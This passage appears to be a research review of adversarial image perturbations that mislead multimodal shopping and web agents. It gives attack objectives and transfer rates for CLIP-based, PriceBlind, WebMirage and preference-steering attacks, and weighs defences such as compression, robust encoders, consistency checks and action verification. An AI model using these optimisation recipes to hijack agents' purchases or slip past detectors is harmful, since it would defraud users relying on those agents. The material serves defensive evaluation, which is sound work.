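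A jailbreak has to change how the language model behaves. No ordinary picture means "comply with this request", so the optimisation has to find unusual embeddings that have that effect, and each model probably reacts to those differently. Schaeffer and colleagues' result for shared encoders fits this explanation, because two models with the same encoder receive the same image features but still respond differently. The earlier failures to transfer exact outputs fit it too. Bailey and colleagues' forced sentences and Aichberger and colleagues' forced programs both had a 0% success rate on a model they weren't optimised on.

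The failure may also partly reflect the methods available in 2024, before M-Attack and its successors. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates of 52.3% and 68.9% on two commercial platforms, one of them Gemini. This is evidence against a general rule that jailbreak images can't transfer. However, the gains over the best competing method were only 3.6 and 4.8 points, and a competing method did better on a third platform, ERNIE. The rates come from a GPT-based judge, which the paper treats as an automatic metric, not a substitute for human labels.

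### What an attacker can achieve by changing only what the model sees

Some harmful goals don't require the model to obey the attacker. Nie and colleagues gave closed models violent, sexual, shocking or illegal images and asked whether each was unsafe. Averaged over the four categories, GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the original images but only 9.1% after O-Attack had perturbed them. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models followed the instructions they were given and justified their verdicts by describing harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall.

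In another test, the same attack lowered the average accuracy of six commercial models on questions about photos from 60.7% to 16.1%. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, so this shows that the original content was lost, but not that the attacker controlled the answers.

The moderation test is the closest of these tests to an agent's decision, because its output is a verdict that other software could act on. A shopping agent makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a photo shows the green polo shirt the user asked for. An attacker who can make a grey shirt look green to the agent doesn't need it to follow any command. In Wu and colleagues' captioner attack, GPT-4o acted on false facts far more often than on the attacker's commands.

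## Transfer to closed models when the image sits inside a screenshot

A shopping agent's model usually sees a seller's photo as part of a whole page, and it has to choose an action rather than describe the photo. A perturbation made on open models changes that action only if the closed model misperceives the photo in the same way, still does so when the photo is a small part of a screenshot, and gives the false impression enough weight to choose differently.

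### The CLIP attack

The captioner attack needs an open captioner, so Wu and colleagues also designed an attack for agents made entirely of closed models. They started from a 2023 method that attacked several surrogate models at once to make closed models make mistakes about images, and changed it so that the attacker could choose the mistake.

Their surrogates are four versions of CLIP. Because CLIP matches pictures with captions, the attacker can describe the desired error in words and needs no target picture. The objective is

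maximise Σ_i [ cos( f_i(x + δ), g_i(z) ) − cos( f_i(x + δ), g_i(z⁻) ) ], subject to −ε ≤ δⱼ ≤ ε for every colour value j.

Here f_i and g_i are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and z is the target text. The negative text z⁻ describes what the attacker wants the model to stop recognizing in the image. For a photo of a black phone, the target might be "a white cellphone" and the negative text "a black cellphone".

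The negative text matters because the two descriptions are so similar. If the photo starts with a similarity of 0.30 to the black-phone text and 0.26 to the white-phone text, a perturbation that makes the picture more phone-like in general could raise both to about 0.34 without giving a model any reason to call the phone white. Subtracting the black-phone similarity rewards only changes that raise the white-phone similarity relative to it.

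Wu and colleagues computed the perturbation on a 180-pixel-wide version of the photo and found the small size essential. They suggest that a larger image gives the optimisation more freedom to exploit quirks of the CLIP models. A square image 180 pixels wide has 97,200 colour values, compared with 786,432 at 512 pixels. The size at which the closed model received the photo made little difference, so browser scaling may be less of a problem for this attack than for white-box patches.

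Given only the perturbed photo, GPT-4V wrote a caption equivalent to the target text in 71% of cases under the full attack and 46% when the attack omitted the negative text. When the attack used only one of the four CLIP models as the surrogate, the rate was between 9% and 31%.

### From a false caption to a wrong action

Wu and colleagues then tried the attack on two kinds of agent that run on GPT-4o. In the self-captioning agent, GPT-4o describes each image on the page separately and adds the descriptions to the text it reads when choosing an action. The attack succeeded in 19% of cases. The other agent has no captions, so GPT-4o sees the perturbed photo only within the screenshot, and the attack succeeded in 10% of cases.

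In the self-captioning agent, 38% of GPT-4o's captions contained what the attacker needed, compared with 71% for GPT-4V. The victim models differ, so the drop can't be attributed to the agent setting alone. Half of those GPT-4o captions led to the attacker's goal, compared with about a third in the captioner attack, perhaps because false descriptions work on GPT-4o more often than commands do.

The kind of target text also limits the attack. Wu and colleagues' examples are short descriptions of a picture's content, such as its colour or subject. An image encoder can represent a red chair but has no obvious way to represent a seller's email address or an instruction to add something to the cart. The CLIP attack therefore best suits goals about how an item looks, which are only some of the goals in VisualWebArena-Adv.

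### Why image size and nearby text matter

The fall from 19% to 10% led Wu and colleagues to look for what makes a perturbed photo less effective inside a screenshot. They placed four pictures on a blank background. The first was perturbed, and the other three were unaltered and showed other items. They gave the model the attacker's false description and asked it to select the first picture that matched. They varied the resolution of the pictures and the screenshot, and whether the model also received text describing the original content of the perturbed picture.

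| Resolution of picture and screenshot (pixels) | ASR without text about the original | ASR with text about the original |
|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 128 in 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 256 in 512 | 55% | 38% |

A model choosing at random among four pictures would pick the attacker's 25% of the time, so the differences between rows are more informative than the lowest rates.

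Doubling the picture's resolution raised the success rate by 10 or 11 points without the text and by 16 to 20 points with it. Shrinking the screenshot around the picture also helped, by 15 or 16 points without the text and 5 to 9 points with it. A small picture fills few of the vision encoder's patches, so little of the model's input carries the false content. If the model's software also shrinks a large screenshot before encoding it, the picture loses pixels and part of the perturbation. The white-box tests of WebMirage showed the same dependence on size.

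The text about the original image lowered the attack's success rate in every row, by between 7 and 23 points. The models tend to follow text when it conflicts with an image. This helped the captioner attack, but here it protects the user because the text is true and the false claim is in the pixels.

A seller could also write a false title to match the altered image, but people can read a title and report it. The attack should therefore work best on features the listing doesn't mention, such as the colour of a shirt. Wu and colleagues also expect mobile apps to be more vulnerable than desktop pages, since photos fill more of a small screen.

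### PriceBlind: making an agent buy the expensive item

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, report much higher transfer on a shopping decision. Each of their 200 test scenarios is a page in the style of Amazon, eBay or Taobao with two products, one costing $10 to $50 and the other $200 to $2,000. The user sets a clear price constraint, such as buying the cheapest item. Their attack, PriceBlind, alters the photo of the expensive product within a perturbation budget of 8/255. It succeeds if the model selects that product.

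PriceBlind adds up two losses over two open surrogate models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6:

minimise L_action + 1.5 × L_dec.

L_action is the negative log-probability that the surrogates click on the expensive item's coordinates, given the screenshot and the request. This is the usual white-box objective. L_dec acts only on the embedding of the photo:

L_dec = Σ_m [ 1 − cos(e, c) + 0.5 × cos(e, e₀) ].

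For each surrogate m, e is the embedding of the perturbed photo and e₀ is that of the original. The vector c is the average embedding of 500 photos of cheap goods, such as pens, plastic containers and cleaning supplies. Minimising L_dec moves the photo's embedding towards those of the cheap goods and away from its original meaning. Qian and Kang describe the effect as weakening the link between the product's appearance and its high price, and don't claim that the product looks cheap to the model.

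Both losses contributed on the open agent Mobile-Agent-v2, where the success rate was 45% with L_action alone, 39% with L_dec alone and 82% with both. They then gave the screenshots to three closed models:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered page | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Visible "best deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Visible pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
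| PriceBlind, one surrogate (Qwen-VL) | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| PriceBlind, two surrogates | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a second surrogate. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 13% with Qwen-VL alone, 16% with LLaVA-1.6 alone and 41% with both. It rose to 43% with a third surrogate and 45% with a fourth.

PriceBlind's lead over other transfer attacks is smaller. The best one Qian and Kang re-implemented reached 36% on GPT-4o and 32% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 200 scenarios, each rate near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so leads of five and seven points are only modest evidence that the price-specific loss helps on closed models. The test of each loss separately was on Mobile-Agent-v2, so it doesn't show which of the two transfers to other models.

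Qian and Kang also read the reasoning that models wrote in successful attacks. In 45% of the cases they inspected, the model acknowledged the high price but described the item as better value or a basic option. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attached a neighbouring product's price to the expensive item. They caution that such explanations are written after the fact and may not show what caused the choice.

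In PriceBlind's main test, the price is part of the screenshot, so it reaches the model through the same vision encoder as the perturbed photo and lacks the advantage of arriving as text. Wu and colleagues supplied the text as text input, which may be why their finding that models trust text over images seems to contradict these results.

The transfer rates come from conditions that favour the attacker:

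- Each model had a single turn, in which it received one screenshot and returned one click coordinate. It couldn't open the product page, check the price again or change its mind at the checkout.
- There were only two products. A real results page offers many cheap alternatives.
- The attacker knew the layout. Qian and Kang assume access to the test screenshot or to a stable page template, because L_action needs the coordinates of the expensive item.

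The known layout is probably the most important of these. An attack optimised for fixed coordinates has the same weakness as one optimised for a fixed label. Qian and Kang accept that their setting assumes a stronger attacker than an ordinary merchant uploading an image, and that the rates don't estimate how often a complete agent would fail. The victim models are also old, as the paper was published in July 2026 but tested versions from May and June 2024.

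The closed models chose the expensive product on only 2% of unaltered pages, so the perturbation caused nearly all of the errors. Under these conditions, pixel changes made without access to a closed model's weights can change the model's decisions as well as its captions.

### Preference steering: separating the photo from the description

In PriceBlind, the user has a clear rule that the attacker must make the agent break. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead studies requests that several items satisfy, such as finding a romantic film. The agent must pick one of eight items. The attacker owns one of them and can edit its thumbnail and description, so raising its chance of selection above an even 12.5% benefits the attacker.

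Cross-Modal Preference Steering changes both the description and the thumbnail. For the description, GPT-4.1 proposes small edits that keep the meaning, and the attacker repeatedly queries the victim agent to see how it responds to each version. For the thumbnail, the attacker picks 12 of 19 open image encoders at random at each step and uses them to move the photo's embedding towards a target text and away from a negative one, within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Averaging gradients over random crops lets the attack work on images of any size, so the attacker doesn't have to shrink the photo first as in the CLIP attack.

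The table shows how often the agent picked the attacker's item, with 100 rounds for each model and setting.

| Victim model | Films: text only → text and image | Shopping: text only → text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% → 59% | 67% → 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% → 56% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 26% → 32% | 33% → 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% → 40% | 17% → 21% |

The largest rate, 71%, comes mostly from the description, so it greatly overstates the effect of pixel perturbations. Adding the image raised the rate by 0 to 8 points, 3.5 on average. Each gain is within the sampling error of 100 rounds, but the image never lowered the rate, so a small real effect is likely.

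Jiang and colleagues also tested changing only the image, giving the photo an attribute that shoppers often search for, such as marble for a table. GPT-4.1 chose the item 11.8% of the time before the attack and 18.8% after it. Qwen-2.5-VL's rate rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. The published percentages all fit a sample of 170 pages. If that was the sample, the increase on GPT-4.1 is 12 extra selections, slightly less than two standard errors.

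The same kind of perturbation was also tested on single images, with models asked to describe photos in which, for example, an apple should pass for an orange. On GPT-4.1 this worked in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 45% for bicycles and motorcycles to 95% for cats and dogs. The victim model, the budget and the pool of surrogates were the same as in the test of choices, where the gain was seven points. A success rate on captions is a poor guide to an agent's choices because an agent can perceive a table as marble and still prefer another marble table.

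Two later tests found that Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack barely influences a choice among similar products. In Jiang and colleagues' image-only comparison, it raised the selection rate on GPT-4.1 from 7.1% to 8.2% and left Qwen-2.5-VL at 4.7%. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tested three open models, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, in a mock shop with five products. It includes a black-box baseline labelled AA, apparently the same CLIP attack. The selection rate with AA was never more than one percentage point above the rate for unaltered photos, and on Qwen3-VL it was slightly lower, at 17.4% compared with 19.5%. Both groups wanted to show that their own attack was better, and neither tested the goal that Wu and colleagues designed theirs for.

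### Transfer depends on how closely the models are related

Unlike the attacks above, which aim for a general change in meaning, WebMirage makes a model output the label of the attacker's item. Han and colleagues optimised each perturbation on one open model, then tested it on others without further optimisation. The perturbations transferred well between related models but poorly to others.

| Model used for optimisation | Victim model | Relationship | ASR |
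|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | Same lineage | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | Same lineage | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Same lineage | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | Same lineage | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | Same lineage | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | Same lineage | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | Different architecture | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | Different architecture | 18.6% |
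| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | Different architecture | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | Different architecture | 4.5% |

Models in the same lineage largely share their vision encoders and image preprocessing, so an old perturbation may still work after a company updates or fine-tunes its model.

The perturbation still made the attacker's command more probable on models with a different architecture. Han and colleagues measured the command's negative log-likelihood, which falls as the command becomes more probable. It fell by between 31.6% and 70.0% on the four unrelated victims. From Phi-3 Vision to LLaVA-1.6, it fell from 1.275 to 0.733. If the figure is an average per token, as in the attack's loss, the typical probability of a token rose from about 28% to 48% for that pair, and from about 18% to 89% from CogVLM to CogAgent.

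A large shift in probability often doesn't change the click because the agent acts on the model's output. If the attacker's label rises from 5% to 30% while a competitor's stays at 40%, an agent whose model always chooses the most probable token still clicks the competitor.

The strong results within a lineage contrast with Aichberger and colleagues' wallpaper patch, which failed on a close relative of the models it was optimised on. Their attack needed the victim model to output an exact program, whereas WebMirage needs only the few tokens that the agent's code extracts. This may explain part of the difference, because a shorter target gives the model fewer chances to deviate.

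Seip and Hein's own attack also transfers to fine-tuned versions of the models they optimised on. The attacker perturbs a product photo to draw the model's attention to it and away from the rest of the page, without specifying a target output. The optimisation averages over the photo's possible positions and over random competing products. When the attacker had white-box access and a budget of 8/255, the agent chose the attacker's product in 83.7% of cases on average, compared with about 20% for an unaltered photo.

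Seip and Hein point out that several companies build agents on open models whose licences allow commercial use. Even if a company keeps its own weights secret, an attacker can download a closely related model. For these agents, the 81% to 94% rates within a lineage are a better guide than the rates across architectures. No close public relative is known for the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train themselves, and Han and colleagues didn't test any closed model. Their cross-architecture rates come from attacks built on one model at a time, so an attacker who combined several models might do better.

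### No direct test on the closed models of 2026

No published study appears to have tested a perturbation with a fixed pixel budget on an agent task with a closed model released in 2026, though the literature is growing quickly and one may exist. The closest test is of Dai and colleagues' MIRAGE attack, which succeeded in only 8.4% of cases on GPT-5.4. But MIRAGE relies mostly on repainting, which has no pixel budget, and its only surrogate model was LLaVA. Adding a second surrogate roughly tripled PriceBlind's success on GPT-4o, so optimising MIRAGE on several models could make it considerably more successful.

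*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds misleading icons to screenshots, a change that people can see. The attack succeeded on about 22% of samples against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model and the most robust in the study. This result is weak evidence of how vulnerable an agent is to changes in a photo's pixels, because the icons work by being recognisable.

The results on single images are much more current. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy entered their perturbed photos into the ordinary chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the models described a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants. But the user uploaded one picture and asked for a description, with no surrounding page, competing product, price or action to choose.

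There is also no reliable way to convert such rates into rates for agents. The CLIP attack went from 71% on captions to 10% on agent tasks, though with different victim models, and Jiang and colleagues' perturbation went from 62.5% on captions to a gain of seven points in choices. Applying either ratio to current models would assume that attacks and agents have stayed the same. The newest single-image attacks are much stronger than the CLIP attack, and nobody seems to have measured how much of that advantage remains when the image is inside a page. Newer models may also see small images in a large screenshot in more detail, which could help the attacker as well as the user because the model would also receive more of the perturbation.

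## Defences: image processing, robust encoders and cross-checks

A defender can alter the uploaded photo, inspect the screenshot, replace the vision encoder, compare the image with other evidence, or check the action before the browser carries it out. Most of these defences make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. A low attack success rate (ASR) therefore means little without the agent's clean accuracy, which is its success rate on unattacked pages.

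### Processing the photo before the model sees it

The simplest defence changes the screenshot's pixels slightly, hoping to damage the perturbation more than the screenshot itself. JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and added noise shifts every colour value at random.

Han and colleagues applied all three to every product image on the page, including the one WebMirage had perturbed. Clean accuracy started at 100% in their tests because they kept only tasks the agent had completed. Qian and Kang tried JPEG and blur against the white-box version of PriceBlind, which makes a phone agent buy the expensive item.

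| Attack | Processing | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMirage | None | 91.9% | 100% |
| WebMirage | JPEG, quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| WebMirage | Gaussian blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| WebMirage | Noise up to 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| WebMirage | Noise up to 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| PriceBlind | None | 82% | 96% |
| PriceBlind | JPEG, quality 50 | 72% | 94% |
| PriceBlind | Gaussian blur | 68% | 92% |

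In the WebMirage tests, blur does not reduce the agent's normal task performance, but it stops only about one attack in ten. Strong noise halves the attack success rate, but the agent then fails more than 40% of the tasks it could do before.

Random noise is an inefficient defence because its effects on the encoder mostly cancel out. If all 588 colour values in a 14-by-14-pixel patch have equal influence on a feature the encoder computes, a perturbation that moves each value by 16 in the most harmful direction adds up to 9,408 units of influence. Random shifts of up to 16 typically add up to about 220. Real perturbations are less perfectly aligned, but noise strong enough to mask them still spoils the image.

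Qian and Kang also varied the strength of JPEG compression. PriceBlind's ASR stayed high even under aggressive compression and was higher than that of the other attacks at every setting. This may be partly because they randomly resized and padded the screenshot while optimising, which favours perturbations that survive small changes.

Compression and blur can work much better against other attacks. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two open models, OS-Atlas and UGround, that answer with screen coordinates instead of an element's label. They perturbed whole screenshots with a budget of 16/255 to move the click onto another, randomly chosen element. The attack succeeded in 44.9% of cases on OS-Atlas and 62.7% on UGround, but in only 2.3% to 4.6% after a fixed JPEG compression or blur, which lowered clean accuracy by at most five percentage points.

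The attack has to place the click precisely. The median target covered only 0.8% of the screen, and the models write coordinates from 0 to 1,000, so one wrong hundreds digit moves the click by a tenth of the screen. When Ran and Zhao only wanted the click to miss the right element, the attack still worked in 13% to 21% of cases after processing, compared with 73% to 75% before. They also fitted each perturbation to a single screenshot, whereas WebMirage optimises over many versions of a page, which probably makes its perturbations more robust, although nobody has tested this directly.

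### Searching the screenshot for signs of an attack

A detector tries to block suspicious pages instead of altering the image. Most detectors look for instructions injected into text, but WebMirage doesn't inject any. The listing's title and description are genuine, and the perturbation takes effect only when the agent's model encodes the image. WebSentinel, a detector of this kind, reduced WebMirage's attack success rate only from 91.9% to 86.5%, with a clean accuracy of 98.6%.

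The captioner attack produces text, so a detector that reads the captions might catch a command in them. It would have more trouble with a false price, which looks like any other price.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, built a detector specifically for agents that read screenshots. It combines two signals:

- It measures how much the contrast between neighbouring pixels varies across the image. Du and colleagues observed that malicious pages tend to be unusually smooth, so a low score triggers an alarm.
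- It extracts the visible text with ordinary character-recognition software, reading the image once as it is and once with near-white areas inverted to reveal faint writing. It then looks for phrases that try to make an agent act, such as requests for passwords.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on eight existing attacks, including WebInject and the perturbed images from Wu and colleagues' benchmark. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to judge the same images.

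| Images | Flagged by SnapGuard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' attacks, embedded images | 75% | 4% |
| Wu and colleagues' attacks, screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| WebInject | 53% | 0% |
| Misleading pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| Harmless embedded images | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o caught most of the attacks that people could read, but almost none of the pixel perturbations. Five text-based detectors, which received the text extracted from each image, each caught at most 7% of the WebInject pages and of either set from Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

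SnapGuard did better, but the most important setting for a shopping agent is a perturbed photo inside a screenshot. There it flagged 13% of attacks and 14% of harmless screenshots, so its alarms did not help tell them apart. This is unsurprising because SnapGuard scores the whole page, and a photo covering less than 5% of it can hardly change the score. WebInject perturbs most of the page and is easier to notice.

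False alarms also add up over a task. If each harmless screenshot has an independent 14% chance of triggering one, 78% of ten-page tasks will trigger at least one. The check takes 1.8 seconds per screenshot, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o.

### Training the encoder to resist perturbations

Adversarial fine-tuning changes how the encoder responds to perturbed pictures. For each training picture, the defender uses PGD to find the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from its original value. The defender then adjusts the encoder's weights so that the perturbed picture gets the original embedding again. In one common form, the objective is

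minimise over f: Σ_x max_δ ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖², subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε.

Here f is the encoder being trained and f₀ is a frozen copy of the original. Training needs no captions or labels. Because clean pictures keep roughly their old embeddings, the defender can use the new encoder in an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model.

Qian and Kang tested Robust-CLIP, an encoder with this kind of training. It reduced PriceBlind's ASR from 82% to 58% and clean accuracy from 96% to 93%. AdPO, which trains a model to prefer some replies to others, reduced the ASR to 53% and clean accuracy only to 95%. Both struck a better balance between lowering the ASR and preserving clean accuracy than JPEG or blur did on the same benchmark, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

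Qian and Kang suspect that robust training mainly stops large, arbitrary shifts in the embedding. PriceBlind instead moves the embedding towards those of ordinary cheap goods, where many natural images lie. They didn't test this explanation.

A preliminary test of PriceBlind makes even the partial improvement hard to interpret. Its ASR was 82% on a standard CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The last three encoders are not specially hardened, yet they reduced the ASR at least as much as Robust-CLIP and AdPO did. Some of a robust encoder's benefit may therefore come from the attacker having used a different encoder, and that part would disappear if the attacker obtained the new weights and recomputed the perturbation.

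### Comparing the image with the text

The captioner attack works because the agent's model relies on a false caption over its own reading of the screenshot. Wu and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-4o detect the conflict. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 31% of cases.

The first defence was a system prompt that told the model to trust the image when it disagreed with the text and to ignore malicious instructions. Neither this nor a stricter prompt, which told the model to stop immediately if it saw an inconsistency, lowered the attack success rate (ASR). Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before the agent read it lowered the ASR to 27.5%, or about seven fewer successful attacks if the rate covers all 200 tasks. Paraphrasing can soften a command, but a faithful paraphrase preserves false information such as a wrong price.

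The consistency check worked far better. The main model receives each image on the page separately and writes its own caption for it, which replaces the existing text if the two disagree. This brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero. Like self-captioning, the check requires many extra calls to the main model.

An attacker who knows about the check can use the CLIP attack to mislead GPT-4o itself. Wu and colleagues didn't test this attack on an agent with the check. In their test of the self-captioning agent, 38% of GPT-4o's captions contained what the attacker needed, and they took that share as an upper bound on the ASR. The real rate would probably be lower, because the self-captioning agent did what the attacker wanted in only 19% of cases. But the bound applies only to the CLIP attack. Several of the single-image attacks published in 2026 change the captions of newer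 closed models in well over half of cases, so a current attacker might exceed the 38% bound.

The consistency check was nearly useless against WebMirage. The attack success rate was 90.5%, and clean accuracy fell to 92.5%. WebMirage doesn't depend on a false description, since the model can correctly describe a lamp as a lamp and still click it instead of one that suits the user better.

### Randomising the labels

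WebMirage has to make the model output the label of the attacker's item, so Han and colleagues tested a defence that makes this label unpredictable. An element normally labelled A might get D7F3C9 instead, and the software generates new labels at every step. On 630 shopping tasks with the agent SeeAct, this cut the average attack success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, the largest reduction in their tests.

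Random labels also cut clean accuracy from 100% to 15.9%. The open models tested were evidently bad at matching an element to a random six-character string and copying it out correctly. With LLaVA-1.5, the agent completed 10.8% of clean tasks and the attack succeeded in 11.8% of cases. With MiniCPM-o, the figures were 5.3% and 5.5%. The attack succeeded about as often as the agent completed clean tasks, so these results are only weak evidence that random labels protect a working agent.

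Han and colleagues suggest training models to handle random labels, but leave open whether the protection would survive that training. A model that copies such labels reliably might also copy the attacker's.

### Checking the action before it happens

The last chance to intervene is after the model chooses an action and before the browser executes it. WebGuard, which rates the risk of a proposed action, had no effect on WebMirage, whose ASR stayed at 91.9%. Shopping agents are supposed to click on products, so the action doesn't look risky.

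A more specific check can do much better. Qian and Kang tested Verify-then-Act, in which a separate module checks critical constraints, such as the price limit, before the model may act. They recommend reading prices with a separate text-recognition system instead of the model that looks at the product photo. Verify-then-Act reduced PriceBlind's ASR from 82% to 12%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 88%. Adding Robust-CLIP brought the ASR to 9% and clean accuracy to 87%.

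Whether using both defences is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Together, they make the agent fail nine more of every 100 clean tasks and prevent 73 hijacked purchases in every 100 attacked tasks. If all errors were equally bad, the defences would do more good than harm only when more than about 11% of pages were under attack. A wrong purchase is usually much worse than a failed task, so the defences could be worthwhile at much lower attack rates.

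The check also needs a rule to enforce. In a supplementary test without defences, PriceBlind succeeded in about 68% of cases when the user asked for an item strictly under $50, 91% when the user wanted something "budget-friendly", and 95% when the user wanted the best deal quickly. The last two requests, where the attack succeeded most often, contain no number to check. The check would not help against WebMirage either, since several products on the page satisfy the request and the attacker's can be one of them.

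Qian and Kang acknowledge that an attacker could also target the text-recognition system. This would be difficult for a seller who controls only the photo if the price is printed elsewhere on the page, and impossible if the check reads the price from the page code.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these tests have the same gap. The researchers computed a perturbation for an undefended agent, switched on a defence, and measured how often the old perturbation still worked. A real attacker who learned about the defence would compute a new one. If the defence is a processing step T, such as compression or added noise, the attacker can include it in the objective:

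maximise E_T[ log p(y | T(x + δ), q) ], subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε.

E_T is the average over any random choices T makes. PGD then finds a perturbation that works after processing. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, but attackers have already dealt with similar obstacles. WebInject uses a neural network to imitate colour conversion, and the malicious image patch attack uses a differentiable approximation of resizing.

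By this standard, the evidence is thin. Ran and Zhao describe their own JPEG and blur tests as non-adaptive, meaning that the attack ignores the defence. Han and colleagues froze each perturbation before testing it, and they use "adaptive defence" to mean that the defender responds to the attack. Qian and Kang report no attack recomputed against their defences. The attacks used to test SnapGuard all predate it. SnapGuard's smoothness score is a single number with a fixed threshold, so a site owner could probably pass that part of the test by adding texture to the page.

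Wu and colleagues came closest, with a 38% figure that accounts for an attacker who switches methods, though they estimated it from another agent. They did run full tests of agents with an added evaluator or value function. Each addition lowered the attack success rate when the attacker ignored it but raised the rate when the attacker took it into account, so a non-adaptive test would have shown only the improvement.

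Non-adaptive tests are still informative when a defence fails them. Safety prompts, WebSentinel and WebGuard barely slowed attackers who made no effort to evade them, and a better-prepared attacker would do at least as well. Successful defences are harder to trust. The reduction from random labels, for example, was measured with perturbations made for ordinary labels. WebMirage already rebuilds the labels at every optimisation step, so an attacker could draw random labels there too. Han and colleagues didn't try this, and their models complete only 15.9% of clean tasks under random labels, so we would learn little from them about agents that can use such labels.

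## Whether counting pixel perturbations biases comparisons between screenshot and text agents

A developer can avoid pixel perturbations by building a text-only agent with no captioner. Every such perturbation has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on this agent, even if its model obeys every instruction it reads, because the altered pixels never reach the model.

Screenshot-only agents are immune to text that the browser doesn't display, just as text-only agents are immune to pixel perturbations. *AdvAgent* (2024) puts its attack text in page attributes such as aria-label, which names an element for screen readers and doesn't change how the page looks. The attacker in *Genesis* (2025) can also make text fully transparent. *Not an A11y* (2026) tests text in Android's accessibility data that an agent reads and the user never sees. An agent that takes both a screenshot and page text is open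 to all of these attacks and to pixel perturbations.

Benchmark designers therefore settle part of the ranking when they choose the attacks. Suppose a share w of the cases are pixel perturbations, which succeed against the screenshot agent at rate a. The rest are text injections that both agents read, and these succeed against both at rate t. The overall rates are

screenshot agent: w × a + (1 − w) × t

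text-only agent: (1 − w) × t

The gap is w × a, where w is the share of test cases that are pixel perturbations and a is their success rate against the screenshot agent. If a is 90%, the screenshot agent looks 45 points worse when half the cases are perturbations and 9 points worse when a tenth are. The agents are the same in both benchmarks, so the change comes entirely from the designer's choice of w.

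Whether the gap is a bias depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. Someone choosing an agent to browse strangers' listings needs to know how exposed it is, so the comparison should include the text-only agent's 0%, which reflects real protection. But the 0% doesn't measure how well a model resists manipulation in the input it receives, which is what someone choosing a model needs to know. A single average over both kinds of attack measures neither exposure nor resistance.

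### The case against counting them

Researchers usually put far more work into pixel attacks than into the text attacks they report in the same table. Han and colleagues gave the text attack EIA one fixed template, which succeeded in 4.8% to 9.6% of cases. They optimised WebMirage's images over hundreds of passes with exact gradients, and these succeeded in 85.4% to 96.2%. Both attacks ran on the same screenshot agents, so the table doesn't compare screenshot agents with text agents. Using the EIA row to estimate the attack success rate against a text-only agent would also base the estimate on a single unrevised template.

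This objection is right about the table, but it supports optimising the text as well rather than leaving out the images. Several studies offer evidence on how much the text results would rise.

Another objection is that outsiders can't run white-box attacks on closed models. An ASR of 90% on an open model with 7 billion parameters is weak evidence about an agent built on GPT-5.4 or Claude. But a white-box attack needs only the weights of the component that receives the image. The captioner attack by Wu and colleagues worked on agents with closed main models because the captioner was open. If an agent has no open component, the relevant figure is the transfer rate.

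Perturbations also transfer less well inside a screenshot than on single images. A benchmark that uses the transfer rate measured inside screenshots already gives the attack little weight, so excluding it as well would discount it twice for the same weakness.

### The case for counting them

Sellers can upload product photos to any shopping site that accepts them, so an attacker can post a perturbed image there. But the evidence that these attacks work comes from controlled browsers and stored screenshots. Using the published success rates in a benchmark therefore means assuming that a site's own compression and resizing do little damage to the perturbation.

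White-box rates also apply, directly or almost directly, to agents that companies build on open models. Excluding white-box results as unrealistic would hide the risk to the most exposed users, although nobody seems to have published how many there are.

Altered images are harder for shoppers to notice than altered text in a product description, but not harder than text in an aria-label or in transparent type, which shoppers can't see either. Hidden text differs from a perturbation in that the site's operator can find it by searching the page code, and an ordinary seller often can't add it, because the site controls the code around each listing. Stealth is therefore a much stronger reason to include pixel attacks when the attacker is a seller than when the attacker owns the page.

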